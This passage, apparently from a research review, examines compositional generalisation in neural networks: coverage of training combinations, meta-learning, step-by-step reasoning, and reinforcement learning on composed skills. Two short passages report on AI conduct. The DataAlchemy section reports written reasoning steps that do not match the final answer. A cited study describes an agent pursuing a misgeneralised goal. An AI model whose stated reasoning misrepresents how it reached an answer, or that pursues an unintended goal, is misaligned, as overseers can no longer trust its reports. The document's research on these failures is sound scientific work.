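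The form of the task description made little difference. With 16 modules in groups of three, R² on new tasks was 1.00 when the network received a list of strengths or an instruction in words, and 0.97 when it had to infer the task from examples. When the network worked from examples, a linear decoder could recover the modules well from the third hidden layer (R² = 0.90) but not from the input. Decodability and accuracy on new tasks rose together. Some networks that received the strengths directly lost this information in their deeper layers, and these networks generalised badly. The correlation doesn't show that the networks use the information in the form the decoder finds.

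Scale didn't make up for poor coverage. Accuracy dropped when a module never occurred in training or when the modules fell into disconnected groups. It also dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

### Where the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the required data against different quantities, such as the number of symbols or the number of modules. With n symbols, each random table in *The Coverage Principle* has n² separate entries, and any learner has to see them. The required data grows as n^2.26, or as the number of entries to the power 1.13. Relative to what there is to learn, this is not far from the optimistic results, such as growth in proportion to the number of modules. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the required data by 4.8 and the number of possible inputs by 8, so the share of inputs that training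 must include falls.

Coverage also explains why an ordinary network failed badly on Wiedemer's pictures while ordinary networks generalised in the work of Redhardt and colleagues. Wiedemer's network trained almost entirely on pairs in which one figure had its base form, and it did well when it trained on random combinations instead. Giving a network the combining rule in advance seems most useful when training includes few combinations.

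The two findings on model size are also compatible. A small network may lack the capacity for the general solution, and enlarging it then helps, as in the experiments of Redhardt and colleagues. The smallest Transformer in *The Coverage Principle* could already learn its task, but it lacked evidence about which fragments were equivalent, and adding parameters couldn't make up for that. The studies also score models differently. An R² of 0.95 allows small errors in every output, and exact match would mark all of those outputs wrong.

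The failures of direct models on compositions of bijections are harder to explain. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, the training sequences covered nearly every function in every position, and direct models still got no new sequence right. One reason may be the small number of functions. Training can show that two different bijections are interchangeable on some pair of letters only if the same function follows both. With six functions, no repeats and 80% of the pairs in training, this happens for only two or three functions on average, compared with up to 50 contexts in the random tables. That would make learning slow but not impossible, and two-layer models in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* did learn a similar task with suitable weight decay.

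Studies disagree about how reliably training finds a general solution when the data permit one. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks develop a compositional internal structure only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. Outside that range, training produces what the paper calls fractured solutions. This finding is hard to reconcile with the steady gains Redhardt and colleagues found from larger networks, unless networks can generalise well without the internal structure that Do and colleagues look for.

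### New combinations and new values

Training on more combinations can't help with a value that is missing from the training data. In a simulator that makes videos of moving balls, a heavy ball at a familiar speed may be a new combination, but a ball faster than any in training has a speed the data doesn't cover. According to the survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), Kang and colleagues found that larger video models became perfect in distribution but still failed on out-of-distribution and combinatorial tests. The survey takes this as evidence that the models imitate cases instead of learning rules.

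That conclusion would be stronger for new combinations than for new speeds. Several laws of motion can fit all the training videos and differ only at higher speeds, so a failure there may just mean that the model learned the wrong one. For new combinations, theorems like Wiedemer's describe conditions under which the training data determine the answer. Adding combinations to the training set is therefore a sensible remedy for failures on new combinations, but useless for failures at new speeds.

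### Varying the generator

Researchers can change the generator from one training example to the next instead of training a model on more output from one generator. Lake and Baroni did this in 2023 with *meta-learning for compositionality*, which Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Compositional-ARC*. Each training example has its own small grammar and a few study examples. If "dax" means a green circle, "dax fep" three green circles and "zup" a red circle, then "zup fep" must mean three red circles. The same words have other meanings in the next training example, so memorising meanings doesn't help, and the model has to learn to infer a grammar and apply it. After training on 100,000 grammars, Lake and Baroni's Transformer could interpret new instructions in new grammars about as systematically as people do.

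Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to pictures on a 10-by-10 grid. An object's shape, colour and the presence of a second object each signal a change, such as a rotation, a reflection or a shift by one cell. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects might move down and green ones flip, so a green L does both. The model sees 12 study examples, each with one or two signals, then must transform an object with all three. The three-change combinations in the test puzzles never occurred as answers in training.

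The table compares their 5.7-million-parameter model with much larger language models. In the easier version, the study examples show the full triple. Each score is the percentage of grids with every cell correct.

| Model | Study examples show the triple | Study examples show only single changes and pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0 | 0.5 |
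| 8-billion-parameter model trained on similar puzzles | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| The same, with further training on the study examples | not tested | 78.2 |
| Meta-learned model | 99.9 | 78.3 |

The general models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The comparison also favoured the small model, which had trained on about 83,000 puzzles in exactly this format. The comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model is more informative. Its score rose from almost 0 to 78% after further training on the study examples of the test puzzles, so it evidently had the capacity for the task but lacked practice with these rules.

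The meta-learned model averaged 86.7% over four splits. It still scored 75.3% without study examples of single changes, but only 21.0% without examples of pairs. Even a model trained on thousands of grammars therefore needs examples of some combinations from the current one, much as Ramesh's models needed a few chains of several functions. Meta-learning reduces the number of combinations needed for each new grammar, but it requires generating a great many grammars.

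*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) trained a hypernetwork only on single transformations of one-dimensional rows of coloured cells, such as mirroring a pattern or filling a gap, then tested it on compositions of two. Exact-match accuracy was close to zero, even though the test included solved examples of each composition. Because training never combined transformations, each one would be an isolated point in a graph like the one for the six modules.

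## Written-out steps and reinforcement learning

Many of the models that generalised from a small share of the combinations wrote out their intermediate results. Suppose a prompt tells the model to apply the functions f₁ to f_K in turn to a string s₀. A step-by-step model writes s₁, then s₂, and so on. Ideally, it works out each string from the next function and the string it has just written, so that it learns

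$$p(s_j \mid f_j,\, s_{j-1}).$$

A model that works like this should have little trouble with a new combination, because it has practised every step and only the order is new. But nothing forces the model to work like this. It also sees the rest of the prompt and all its earlier steps, so what it actually learns is

$$p(s_j \mid f_1,\dots,f_K,\, s_0,\dots,s_{j-1}).$$

If one function always follows another in the training data, the model can choose its next step from the previous function alone and ignore the instruction. It will then get every training example right but fail when the order changes.

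Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, measured how much written-out steps help on questions about 1,000 invented entities. They trained 12-layer Transformers on single facts about all the entities, but the multi-step questions in training covered only 90% of them. The test consisted of multi-step questions about the other 10%. A composition question might be "In which city is Alice's employer headquartered?" The table shows the percentage correct, with partial credit for sorting.

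| Task | Step-by-step, answer | Step-by-step, intermediate results | Direct, answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composing 2 lookups | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Sorting 3 entities | 92 | 99 | 18 |
| Sorting 4 entities | 83 | 98 | 4 |
| Finding the largest or smallest of 3 | 96 | 95 | 91 |
| Finding the entity that meets 2 conditions | 1 | 93 | 0 |
| Finding the entity that meets 3 conditions | 7 | 84 | 0 |

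Every model scored 100% on questions about the other entities. The direct model had trained on both facts it needed about Alice, but it couldn't chain them for someone who had never appeared in a multi-step question. The step-by-step model wrote down her employer first, which left only a single lookup.

Writing out steps barely helped the model find the entity that meets several conditions. The intermediate results were mostly right, so the model must have failed to get from them to the answer. Writing out steps seems to help only if the model can do every step, including the last.

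### DataAlchemy

Zhao and colleagues, whose total-variation bound is empty when the supports are disjoint, also tested step-by-step models on a generator of their own, called DataAlchemy. Its strings consist of capital letters, and it has two main functions. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. "Shift" moves the first letter of the string to the end. In the main experiment each example applies two functions, which makes four possible pairs:

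| Pair | Start | Intermediate result | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rotate, rotate | APPLE | NCCYR | APPLE |
| rotate, shift | APPLE | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| shift, rotate | APPLE | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| shift, shift | APPLE | PPLEA | PLEAP |

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch and tested them under four conditions. A response counts as an exact match only if both the intermediate result and the answer are right.

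| Condition | Example of training pairs | Example of test pair | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same pairs | rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| New combination | rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
| One new function | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| Only new functions | rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

A model trained only on rotate–rotate has had no examples of "shift" to learn from, so the two scores of 0% don't measure how well models combine functions. The score of 0.01% does concern a held-out combination, because training includes both functions in both positions.

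The model's intermediate result on shift–shift was always right, but its final answer was almost always wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model applies the most similar pair from training instead. In this training set, "rotate" always follows an initial "shift", so the model can learn to rotate at that point without using the second instruction.

The score fits this explanation. Rotating PPLEA gives a different string from shifting it, and the two operations give the same result only for strings such as ANAN. These make up 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%. If the test used four-letter strings, as one of Zhao and colleagues' other experiments did, a model that always rotated at the second step would get about the score they report.

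Zhao and colleagues also found the reverse pattern, with wrong steps and right answers. Models trained only on rotate–shift and tested on shift–rotate got every intermediate result wrong and every answer right. The order of the two functions doesn't affect the answer, so the models could still rotate and then shift, as in training. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that written steps can be unfaithful. But it is not surprising that a model trained on a single pair ignores the instructions, because it can get every training example right without using them.

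When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a share of only 0.00015 of examples from the unseen pair, it quickly learned to handle that pair. For a data set of all four-letter strings, that share would be about 69 examples. They attribute the quick recovery to similar patterns in the original training data. The recovery also suggests that the model could already shift, and that its original training had lacked only evidence that the second instruction mattered.

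### The "mirage" claim

Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is "a brittle mirage when it is pushed beyond training distributions". In a reply on his website, Sean Goedecke says he doesn't think theirs "is a very good paper" and points out that its main model is a small Transformer with about 600,000 parameters. But size is probably not the main problem, because Zhao and colleagues also trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned two pretrained ones, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and these failed in similar ways.

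The number of functions is a more serious limitation. Two functions make only four pairs, one of which returns the original string and two of which are composition equivalent. Holding out any pair leaves one function with only one possible successor in training, so that function perfectly predicts the next step. A larger model can learn this shortcut as well as a small one.

The shortcut stops working when there are more functions. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models got nearly every held-out sequence right. In their training data, each function appeared with four different successors on average, even when the sequences were only two functions long.

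*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contains a harder test. One operation appears in training only in one-step examples, while other operations also appear in chains, so the model never sees that operation before or after another one. Step-by-step models still handled it with high accuracy in chains of up to nine steps, whichever operation the experimenters excluded from the training chains. Direct models did poorly throughout.

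These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that step-by-step reasoning breaks down outside the training distribution, but they also don't show that writing out steps makes coverage unnecessary. The parity models of Abedsoltan and colleagues wrote out their steps too, yet they did no better than guessing when training never used one position at one particular step. DataAlchemy does show that a model can follow a correct step with a wrong one, so a plausible chain of steps is weak evidence that the answer is right.

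Zhao and colleagues also changed the format of their test questions by inserting, deleting or replacing single symbols. Accuracy fell as the number of changes grew, and insertions lowered it most. Changes to the string or the function names lowered accuracy more than changes to other words. Some of this difference would be expected with any solver, since deleting a function's name removes information the solver needs.

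### Chains longer than any in training

Longer chains are a separate difficulty, because the model has to get the number of steps right as well as each step. When Zhao and colleagues trained models only on four-letter strings, the models failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to reach four. Models trained on only one number of steps likewise failed on other numbers.

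In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) wrote tasks as programs in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations are easy for a Transformer to carry out. They conjectured that a Transformer trained on short inputs tends to succeed on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out simpler programs that work only on the training lengths.

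Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that this agreed with most of the successes and failures known at the time. They also used it to rewrite addition and parity problems in formats that greatly improved accuracy at longer lengths. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a certain class of functions, an idealised learner that prefers simple solutions will find the correct function once it has trained on long enough inputs. Ordinary training may not behave like that learner, so the theorem shows that success is possible but does not guarantee it.

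DataAlchemy's length tests do not meet the condition that training data be varied. If every training string has four letters, the rule "write four letters" fits the data as well as "write as many letters as the input has", and it is simpler. Similarly, a model trained only on two-step chains can learn to stop after two steps.

The results in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* agree with this account. Step-by-step models trained only on single steps solved some chains, but their accuracy dropped as the chains got longer. Models trained on three-step chains, or on a mixture of three-step and five-step chains, did well on longer ones. The five-step chains used only some of the operations, so the models had apparently learned a general way to work through a list of instructions.

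### Learning from rewards

In all these experiments, the training examples showed the model the correct steps. Reinforcement learning can do without them. The model writes several solutions to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method, each solution i gets the score

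$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where r holds the rewards for all the solutions to that question. Training then makes solutions with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less so.

If every solution is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the question. With a success probability of p per solution, a group of G solutions contains at least one success with probability

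$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

If each attempt at a problem has probability p of being correct, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes at least one correct answer is 56% when p is 5%, 15% when p is 1%, and 0.16% when p is 0.01%. Reinforcement learning on a new kind of combination therefore has trouble starting unless the model can already solve a few examples.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Their evidence was that models trained this way lost their lead over the original models when both got many attempts per question. But these were mathematics and coding questions, and the models may have seen similar ones in pretraining. Using invented functions reduces this problem but can't remove what a pretrained model has already learned about combining functions.

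### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 25 string functions meaningless names such as func_16 and taught them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time. They showed the model a function's code and had it solve problems with strings of 3 to 10 letters. They kept the correct solutions, removed the code from the prompts so that the model would have to remember what each name meant, and fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of these examples.

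Next they divided the functions into two sets, trained the model on nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)) with functions from one set, and tested it on nested calls with functions from the other. This resembles the test in which one operation appeared only in one-step examples, except that the model now had to find the steps itself.

Yuan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with *rejection fine-tuning*, in which the model writes solutions and then trains on the ones with correct answers. The table shows approximate accuracy on nested calls of two and three functions.

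| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two functions | 15% | under 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

On four functions, reinforcement learning with nested calls raised accuracy from about 1% to 15%. On five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues described the opposite pattern. This widening lead is good evidence that reinforcement learning made new solutions available.

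Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the responses to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on nested calls, over half of the responses ignored the nesting and dealt with only one function. Afterward, none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out an individual function.

Those mistakes may have come from unfamiliar intermediate strings. One function puts each letter between double angle brackets, which turns 10 letters into 50 characters. The next function then receives all 50, although the model had practised on inputs of at most 10 letters. A step in a chain can therefore lie outside the training support even if the functions are familiar.

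The list of functions contains some duplicates. Two functions repeat a string, two rotate it and two interlace it with another, and each pair differs only in how the code works. Randomly dividing the functions between training and testing would separate some of these pairs, so parts of the test would be less new than they look. But all the models were given the same test, so duplicates can't explain why reinforcement learning did so much better than rejection fine-tuning.

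It is less certain that the model learned a new skill. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in its pretraining data. Fine-tuning it on 116,000 single-function solutions may have taught it to stop after one function, and reinforcement learning may only have undone that habit. Testing the original model on nested calls with the code visible would help distinguish the two explanations.

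The same worry applies to the transfer that Yuan and colleagues found. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After learning the basic skills for Countdown, the model solved about 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions, with no Countdown problems, raised this to 35%. A model that hadn't learned those basic skills failed completely.

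*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown to separate longer problems from new combinations. Reinforcement learning let models handle both more numbers than in training and expressions with new structures. The models mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones. They still struggled when most of the operations were on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c − d)). Both examples have four numbers, so length alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

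### Does the reward training need combinations?

Yuan and colleagues' model learned little about nesting from rewards on single functions. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on those skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the training gave them no incentive to combine skills.

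*Composition-RL* (2026) adds the incentive by joining two existing problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. Training on these pairs improved accuracy on chains of three problems for models of four sizes. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, reached 69% instead of 40%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also helps with the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

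*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an exception to the rule. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, 60 to 70% of the model's programs for some unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, passed every test, up from almost none. The paper contrasts this with *OMEGA* and suggests that code is easier to combine because the model can merge two pieces of a simulation without inventing a new way of reasoning.

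### When supervised examples seem necessary

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a result they describe as "in tension" with that of Yuan and colleagues. Their problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10 and each number has a scrambled name. Each problem gives either the starting number or the result and asks for the other. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on written solutions to problems of 2 to 5 steps, then used reinforcement learning.

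The solutions worked forward from the start, worked backward from the end, or were a mix of the two. Working forward suits problems that ask for the result, and working backward suits the others. The table shows accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 steps.

| Written solutions in training | Before reinforcement learning | After it, on 2–5 steps | After it, on 6–9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
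| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

A model that had seen both methods quickly learned which one to use, but a model that had seen only one never discovered the other. Practice on harder problems, but not easy ones, also improved the methods themselves, particularly working backward.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained whole problems together, so that each part used the answer to the previous part. Reinforcement learning produced large gains on chains of three to five parts if the written solutions included two-part chains, but no gains otherwise, even though the model could solve the parts separately.

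This may be because there are only 11 possible answers. A model that guesses is right one time in 11, so a group of eight guesses contains a correct one 53% of the time. Many of the rewards would go to solutions that didn't combine anything. In Yuan and colleagues' task, a guess at a whole string is almost never right, so a reward is a better sign that the model has applied both functions.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that supervised examples matter when correct solutions are rare. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. A warm-up with supervised examples of composition reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, even though the whole procedure used half as many training tokens.

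### Examples that have no shortcut

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) go further and give nearly all the credit to supervised data. Their models see pairs of coloured grids and have to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The programs draw on a set of 119 basic operations, such as mirroring a grid. Ma and Anand count a task as solved if at least one of 64 programs works on further pairs. The models solved no tasks before fine-tuning.

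Ma and Anand distinguish *reducible* programs from *irreducible* ones. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally is reducible, because a single operation, rotating the grid by 180 degrees, gives the same result. Recolouring a grid and then rotating it is irreducible, because no single operation does both. The pairs of grids that the model sees can create shortcuts too, if a shorter program happens to fit them, so Ma and Anand also chose pairs that no shorter program fits.

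The table shows the share of two-operation tasks that an 8-billion-parameter model solved after training on each kind of example.

| Programs in training | Pairs chosen to exclude shortcuts | Ordinary pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A reducible program composes two operations but is equivalent to a single one, so it doesn't teach the model that it ever needs two. With 250 irreducible examples, the share of solved tasks rose to 33.6%. The solutions used 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the test, so the model hadn't just memorised a few pairs.

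Reinforcement learning added little. When the supervised data contained only single operations, accuracy on two-operation tasks stayed at zero after reinforcement learning. When the supervised data included combinations, reinforcement learning added 2.1 percentage points with 64 attempts and nothing with 256 or more. It had no effect on programs of three or four operations. Adding 500 three-operation examples to the supervised data raised accuracy on three-operation tasks from 1.0% to 10.6%, but accuracy on four-operation tasks rose only from 1.4% to 2.4%.

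These results come from a workshop poster, so they need confirmation. The task is also harder than Yuan and colleagues', where a prompt such as func_2(func_16(x)) names the functions and their order. Ma and Anand's model has to work out which operations to use, and 119 operations make 14,161 ordered pairs, though many of these may not fit together. A model that has never combined two operations will rarely find the right pair by chance, so it almost never earns a reward.

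### A study with known pretraining

All these experiments start from language models whose pretraining data is largely unknown. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. The generator draws a graph of quantities that depend on one another and turns it into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

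They then applied reinforcement learning using problems with different numbers of operations and gave each model up to 128 attempts per test question. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the models became more reliable on the first attempt but solved no more than before with 128 attempts, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, the models solved up to 42 percentage points more with 128 attempts if the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The pretrained model could already solve some problems in that 11 to 14 range, but almost none with 15 or more operations.

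Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second kind of story. The data included problems of every length for the first kind but only two-operation problems for the second. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning on both kinds didn't improve the model's performance on it. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems of that kind. The model could therefore transfer its ability to solve long problems, but only to a kind of story in which it had already learned the basic operations.

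Zhang and colleagues also compared supervised training with reinforcement learning using the same amount of compute. By their formula, one reinforcement-learning question takes about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of supervised text, because the model has to write several solutions. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, using mostly supervised training gave the best accuracy on the first attempt. On problems with 15 to 20, using mostly reinforcement learning worked best, but a combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

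### Reconciling the results

The table compares what the models had learned about combinations before reinforcement learning with what they gained from it.

| Study | Combinations in earlier training | Test | Effect of reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan and colleagues | none in fine-tuning | 3 functions | from about 5% to about 30% |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | none in fine-tuning | 3–5 parts | no gain |
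| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | 2 parts | 3–5 parts | large gain |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | supervised warm-up | 4 functions | from about 40% to about 50% |
| Ma and Anand | none in fine-tuning | 2 operations | stays at 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2–10 operations | 11–20 operations | up to 42 points with 128 attempts |

Most of these results fit the idea that reinforcement learning can extend a model's way of combining parts once the model occasionally gets a combination right for the right reason. Yuan and colleagues' model could get some combinations right without supervised examples of nesting, probably because the prompts spelled out the order and the practice problems had only two functions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts, a much bigger jump from single problems.

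The training data may explain why rejection fine-tuning did poorly in Yuan and colleagues' study while supervised training succeeded in the others. Yuan and colleagues' model trained on its own solutions that had correct answers, but it could get a correct answer without applying both functions. For instance, one function removes characters that aren't letters, so a model that ignores it still gets the right answer when the string contains only letters. Ma and Anand's examples, by contrast, contained programs known to need both operations.

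Two experiments would test this explanation directly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic model could practise two-part chains in reinforcement learning instead of seeing written solutions to them. If early success matters, this should help the model, provided that it solves some of those chains by more than luck. Yuan and colleagues' string model could start on chains of five functions instead of two, and if the explanation is right, it should learn almost nothing.

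## What a fall in accuracy shows about what was learned

Researchers often conclude from a low score on held-out combinations that a model has not learned the rule. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A model that had learned the rule would solve every combination of components it knows.
2. This model fails on some of those combinations.
3. So this model has not learned the rule.

A fall in accuracy on new combinations shows that a model did not learn the rule if two premises are true. The first is that the model really fails on combinations of parts it knows, and the second is that a model that had learned the rule would succeed on them. Most of the controls researchers use, such as checking that the model has mastered each component, support the first premise. The second gets less attention. It assumes that the training data single out one rule and that a model that has learned a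 rule can apply it to any input.

### Several rules can fit the same data

Let f be the rule the tester has in mind, D the set of training inputs and H the set of functions the model can represent. Training can at best narrow the candidates down to

$$V(D) = \{h \in H : h(x) = f(x) \text{ for every } x \in D\}.$$

A wrong answer on a held-out input x* shows that the model computes a function h with h(x*) ≠ f(x*). If V(D) contains such functions, the model may still have fitted its training data perfectly. In SCAN's "jump" split, "jump" occurs in training only as a one-word command, so the data also fit a rule by which "jump" never combines with other words. English has words like this, such as "yes", which is a complete reply but can't be combined into an instruction like "yes twice".

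*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether it mostly failed or mostly succeeded depends on whether the tester meant "find the line" or "find the yellow thing", and nothing in the training mazes favours either reading.

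People have no trouble with "jump twice", although their evidence is no better than the model's. The model's failure is therefore informative, because it shows that training led to a rule that fits the data but that people would not pick. It leaves open whether the model could learn the tester's rule from data that fit no other rule. Ambiguous data also cannot excuse a failure where the data do settle the answer, as in the cases covered by Wiedemer's theorem.

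### Scores that depend on training details

In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) produced the later jump in Transformers' accuracy on COGS. They changed only basic settings, apart from using the same weights in every layer of some models. In PCFG, one of their benchmarks, the model must give the result of list operations such as "reverse" and "copy". The table compares their best average accuracies with earlier ones.

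| Test | Earlier | After the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COGS, held-out combinations | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50% | 85% |
| PCFG, new arrangements | 72% | 96% |
| SCAN, trained on up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| CFQ, splits with maximum compound divergence | 19% | 20% |

Much of the gain on COGS came from removing early stopping. Kim and Linzen stopped training when the model no longer improved on in-distribution validation data. Nearly every model soon scores about 100% on such data, so this score is a poor guide to when to stop. When Csordás and colleagues removed the stopping rule from the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 65%. The original setup was also sensitive to the random seed, and changing it from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy to 2.5%.

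In-distribution accuracy did not predict accuracy on the held-out combinations. Three ways of scaling the word and position vectors all gave 100% on ordinary COGS sentences, but 62%, 78% and 80% on the held-out combinations. The loss on the held-out combinations can also mislead. On COGS and CFQ, it sometimes rose while accuracy improved, because the model became more confident in its remaining mistakes.

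So the original 35% largely reflected one training setup. The remaining failures are harder to explain that way, since the CFQ scores hardly changed and accuracy on the structural cases in COGS stayed close to zero.

### Stopping too early and missing phrases

A model can also produce the right actions but stop in the wrong place. Lake and Baroni found this with recurrent networks, and Csordás and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found it with Transformers. When the experimenters ignored the Transformer's stop signal and cut its output at the correct length, accuracy on SCAN's length split rose from 0 to 53%. When the training examples had up to 26 actions, it rose from 0 to 76%.

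Csordás and colleagues traced the problem to encoding each symbol's absolute position, which lets a model learn to stop at particular positions. Their models instead encoded the distance between symbols. The table gives results for the version that used the same weights in every layer and had to predict when to stop. The last column, derived from SCAN's grammar, gives the share of test commands that don't contain a 24-action phrase like "walk around left thrice".

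| Longest training sequence | Accuracy | Test commands without such a phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 actions | 20% | 19.8% |
| 24 actions | 12% | 12.5% |
| 25 actions | 71% | – |
| 26 actions | 100% | – |

In the first two rows, accuracy is almost exactly what a model would get if it solved every command without such a phrase and failed every command with one. The model could evidently write sequences longer than those it had trained on, as long as it knew the phrases. Training on commands of up to 24 actions includes the eight phrases of this kind, but only as whole commands. Raising the limit to 25 adds 192 commands that join one of these phrases to a single action, and accuracy rises sharply. The "length" split therefore mostly measured how the model handled phrases it had never seen joined to anything, which is the same as the "jump" problem.

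What a repaired failure shows about learning depends on how experimenters repaired it. If forcing the failed network's output to the right length raises its score, the network had already learned more of the rule than its first score suggested. Changing the position encoding requires training a new network. Its success shows that the data were sufficient to learn the rule, but the old network may still have learned something else.

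### Small errors in long calculations

Even a model with the right rule may apply it unreliably. Small errors add up over many steps, as they do when exact match scores a long answer. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, also allow for lucky recoveries. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and a wrong intermediate result turns into a right one with probability at most c, the chance $s_n$ of being right after n steps satisfies

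$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c,$$

and this bound approaches c/(c + ε) as n grows. If recoveries are much rarer than errors, accuracy on long problems tends to almost nothing.

Dziri and colleagues present this as a limit on what Transformers can do. It also makes failure weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule, because the model in the formula has learned it and only makes occasional mistakes. The formula doesn't apply to a model that detects and corrects its errors, because the formula only counts recoveries that happen by chance.

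In their experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in training and failed on larger ones, even when it trained on written-out steps. They then sorted the wrong steps into three kinds:

- a *local error*, where the model had the right inputs and got the operation wrong
- a *propagation error*, where it did the operation correctly on wrong inputs
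- a *restoration error*, where it reached the right value by a wrong calculation

Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues infer that the models could do single steps but could not combine them. But a single early slip in a correct procedure also produces many propagation errors, so we can't tell from this count whether the models were unable to combine steps or combined them correctly but made a slip.

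The paper's better evidence comes from the answers the models got right. Models trained on or prompted with written steps sometimes solved 4-digit by 2-digit multiplications, although their task examples included none of that size. In 82.3% of these correct answers, at least one of the preceding steps was wrong, so the models must have reached many of them without relying on the steps they wrote. Correct answers also tended to involve partial calculations that had occurred in the training data, which suggests that the models were matching fragments of solved problems. Some of this correlation may arise because easy fragments, such as multiplying by zero, are also common.

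The models are long out of date, so GPT-4's 59% accuracy on 3-digit by 3-digit products without examples doesn't show how well current systems perform. Later step-by-step models in small synthetic worlds have done much better on long chains. One example is the model that György and colleagues trained to write out every round of a logical deduction.

### A rule that works in one format

These excuses may not matter to someone who only wants to use the model. If a model can't apply its rule beyond 22 actions, then for practical purposes its rule only covers up to 22 actions. This seems right, and it suggests asking what range of inputs a model's rule covers instead of whether it has one. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) answered this in *Circuit explained* by examining the internal workings of a small Transformer.

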